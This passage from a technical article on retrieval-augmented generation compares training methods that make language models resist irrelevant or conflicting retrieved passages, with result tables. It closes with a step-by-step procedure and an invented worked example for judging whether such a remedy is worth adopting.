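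For RAG, the most useful scores are those with hard distractors on the three retrieval datasets. These are ordinary averages of the three:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5% | 18.4% | 48.3% |
| Prompting | 27.7% | 17.1% | 52.8% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 18.4% | 16.5% | 30.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 27.4% | 36.1% | 51.4% |
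| Reward for the answer and the evidence | 29.7% | 32.7% | 53.2% |

The evidence reward raised the Qwen models' scores by about two points and lowered the Llama model's by more than three. For the largest model, prompting without training gave nearly the same score. Fine-tuning hurt performance in all three cases, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing skills they already had. KAFT and KnowPO show that fine-tuning can work, so the choice of training data probably matters too.

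Their most striking result, a 55% relative gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, appears to be an error. The published average of 55.5% is supposed to be the harmonic mean of eleven scores, but the harmonic mean of those scores is about 44.6%, which would make the gain 25%.

None of these tests identifies either error. A model that learns to look for useful evidence should overinclude less when one passage has the answer, but the results don't show what it does when none does. It might still treat some passage as evidence.

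### Train different parts of the network

A model needs to behave differently when all the retrieved passages are irrelevant than when one of several contains the answer. Training for one behavior can interfere with the other, so two groups of researchers assigned the two behaviors to different parameters.

Xu and colleagues scored each weight matrix in a model by its importance for adherence and for robustness. Matrices important only for adherence learned only from conflicting contexts, and those important only for robustness learned only from irrelevant ones. Matrices important for both received both kinds of example. All of these matrices also learned to classify passages and restate their content. LLaMA2-7B's results on SQuAD 2.0 show what the separation achieved:

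| Method | Adherence | Robustness (avoids irrelevant text) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.2% | 16.4% |
| IRCAN, which strengthens neurons that respond to context | 53.2% | 13.5% |
| RAAT, which trains the model against noisy passages | 39.3% | 40.7% |
| Separate groups, all trained on the same data | 55.9% | 20.7% |
| Separate groups, each with its own data | 69.2% | 44.9% |

IRCAN and RAAT each improved one rate but lowered the other, while the separate training improved both. The 44.9% from separate training isn't comparable with KnowPO's robustness figures, which use the stricter definition.

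Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, work with single neurons in the feed-forward layers. Using about 400 HotpotQA questions, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's prediction when it read relevant and irrelevant passages. They selected 100 neurons for each kind of passage and 30 that mattered for both. The training, called NeuRIT, then has two stages:

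1. **Wholly irrelevant contexts.** The program changes only the neurons for irrelevant passages, and trains the model to end its reply at once.
2. **Partly irrelevant contexts.** The program changes all three groups of neurons and the three layers with the most neurons from the irrelevant and shared groups. The model learns to summarise only the material that helps to answer the question.

Training Llama-3-8B in two stages, first to ignore irrelevant passages and then on mixed passages, raised its average accuracy on seven datasets from 60.1% to 66.3%. On five of those datasets, the first stage alone lowered the average from 62.1% to 61.2%, because the model also began to suppress useful evidence. The second stage alone raised the average to 66.4%, and both stages together raised it to 68.5%. A developer who trains a model to ignore irrelevant passages therefore needs to follow this with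 training on mixed ones.

The separate changes to the selected neurons seem to matter little. Training the same layers without them gave an average of 68.2%. Choosing the layers from randomly sampled neurons gave 63.7%, so the search helped mainly by finding which layers to train.

The accuracy of the finished model improved whether or not the passages contained the answer:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SciQ |
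|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present, before | 79.2% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| Answer present, after | 86.7% | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| Answer absent, before | 20.4% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Answer absent, after | 25.8% | 18.5% | 20.4% |

The last row is odd because the method's first stage trains the model to abstain. A model that abstained whenever the context lacked the answer would score 0%, so the finished model still answered at least some of these questions, and it got more of them right. That is an improvement under the fallback rule, but those correct answers would be mistakes under the context-only rule. Lee, Kim and colleagues present the rise as evidence of robustness, but accuracy alone doesn't show how often the model abstained or copied irrelevant text. They also didn't test passages that contradict the model's memory.

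### Decide whether to accept a remedy

Published gains were measured with particular models, passages and rules, so a developer has to repeat the test on the system where the remedy will be used.

1. **Fix the rule and the limits first.** Write down which replies count as right, how far the target error must fall and how far the other may rise. It is easy to excuse a side effect after seeing the gain.

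2. **Use passages from the real search system.** Include passages that answer the question and passages on the same topic that don't. Huang recommends testing correct passages, misleading ones and ones that omit the answer, because a method that makes a model more faithful can also make it repeat more false statements. Some of the relevant passages should sit beside a strongly distracting one. None of the test passages should come from the training data.

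3. **Collect the memory answers again after any training.** Training can change what the model remembers. If the tester uses only the old memory answers, a changed memory will look like a failure to resist irrelevant text. If the tester uses only the new ones, a model that has forgotten a fact but consistently repeats its new, wrong answer will look robust.

4. **Run both versions on the same questions.** Measure the ignorance rate, the overinclusion rate for each kind of context, and abstention. Include contexts that agree with the model's memory, to detect over-refusal.

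5. **Count the answers that changed in each direction.** If the remedy corrects 60 of 1,000 replies and spoils 40, the net gain is 20. With 100 changed replies, chance alone could produce a difference of about $1.96\sqrt{100} \approx 20$, so this gain is at the limit of what the test can detect.

6. **Weight the errors by how often each kind of context occurs.** A test with equal numbers of conflicting and irrelevant contexts says nothing about that.

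Take the model from the earlier worked example and suppose that the developer adds an entailment filter. All the numbers are again invented:

| Reply | Irrelevant, before | Irrelevant, after | Conflicting, before | Conflicting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context's answer | (empty) | (empty) | 640 | 540 |
| Memory answer | 420 | 640 | 230 | 370 |
| Wrong detail from a passage | 310 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
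| Abstention | 180 | 180 | (included below) | (included below) |
| Something else | 90 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

On irrelevant contexts, overinclusion falls from 31% to 10%. On conflicting contexts, it falls from 8% to 5%, but ignorance rises from 23% to 37%, so the two errors together rise by 11 points. If the errors do equal harm and a share $p$ of these contexts is irrelevant, the filter reduces the total when

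$$21p > 11(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{11}{32} \approx 34\%$$

The filter would be worth adding to a system whose searches fail half the time, but it would make a system with a 10% failure rate worse. If contextual ignorance does more harm, as it might in a system meant to correct outdated facts, searches must fail more often before the filter is worth adding.

The abstention row matters even though it doesn't change here. If another remedy also lowered overinclusion from 31% to 10% but raised abstention from 18% to 39%, the model would give no more correct answers than before under the fallback rule.
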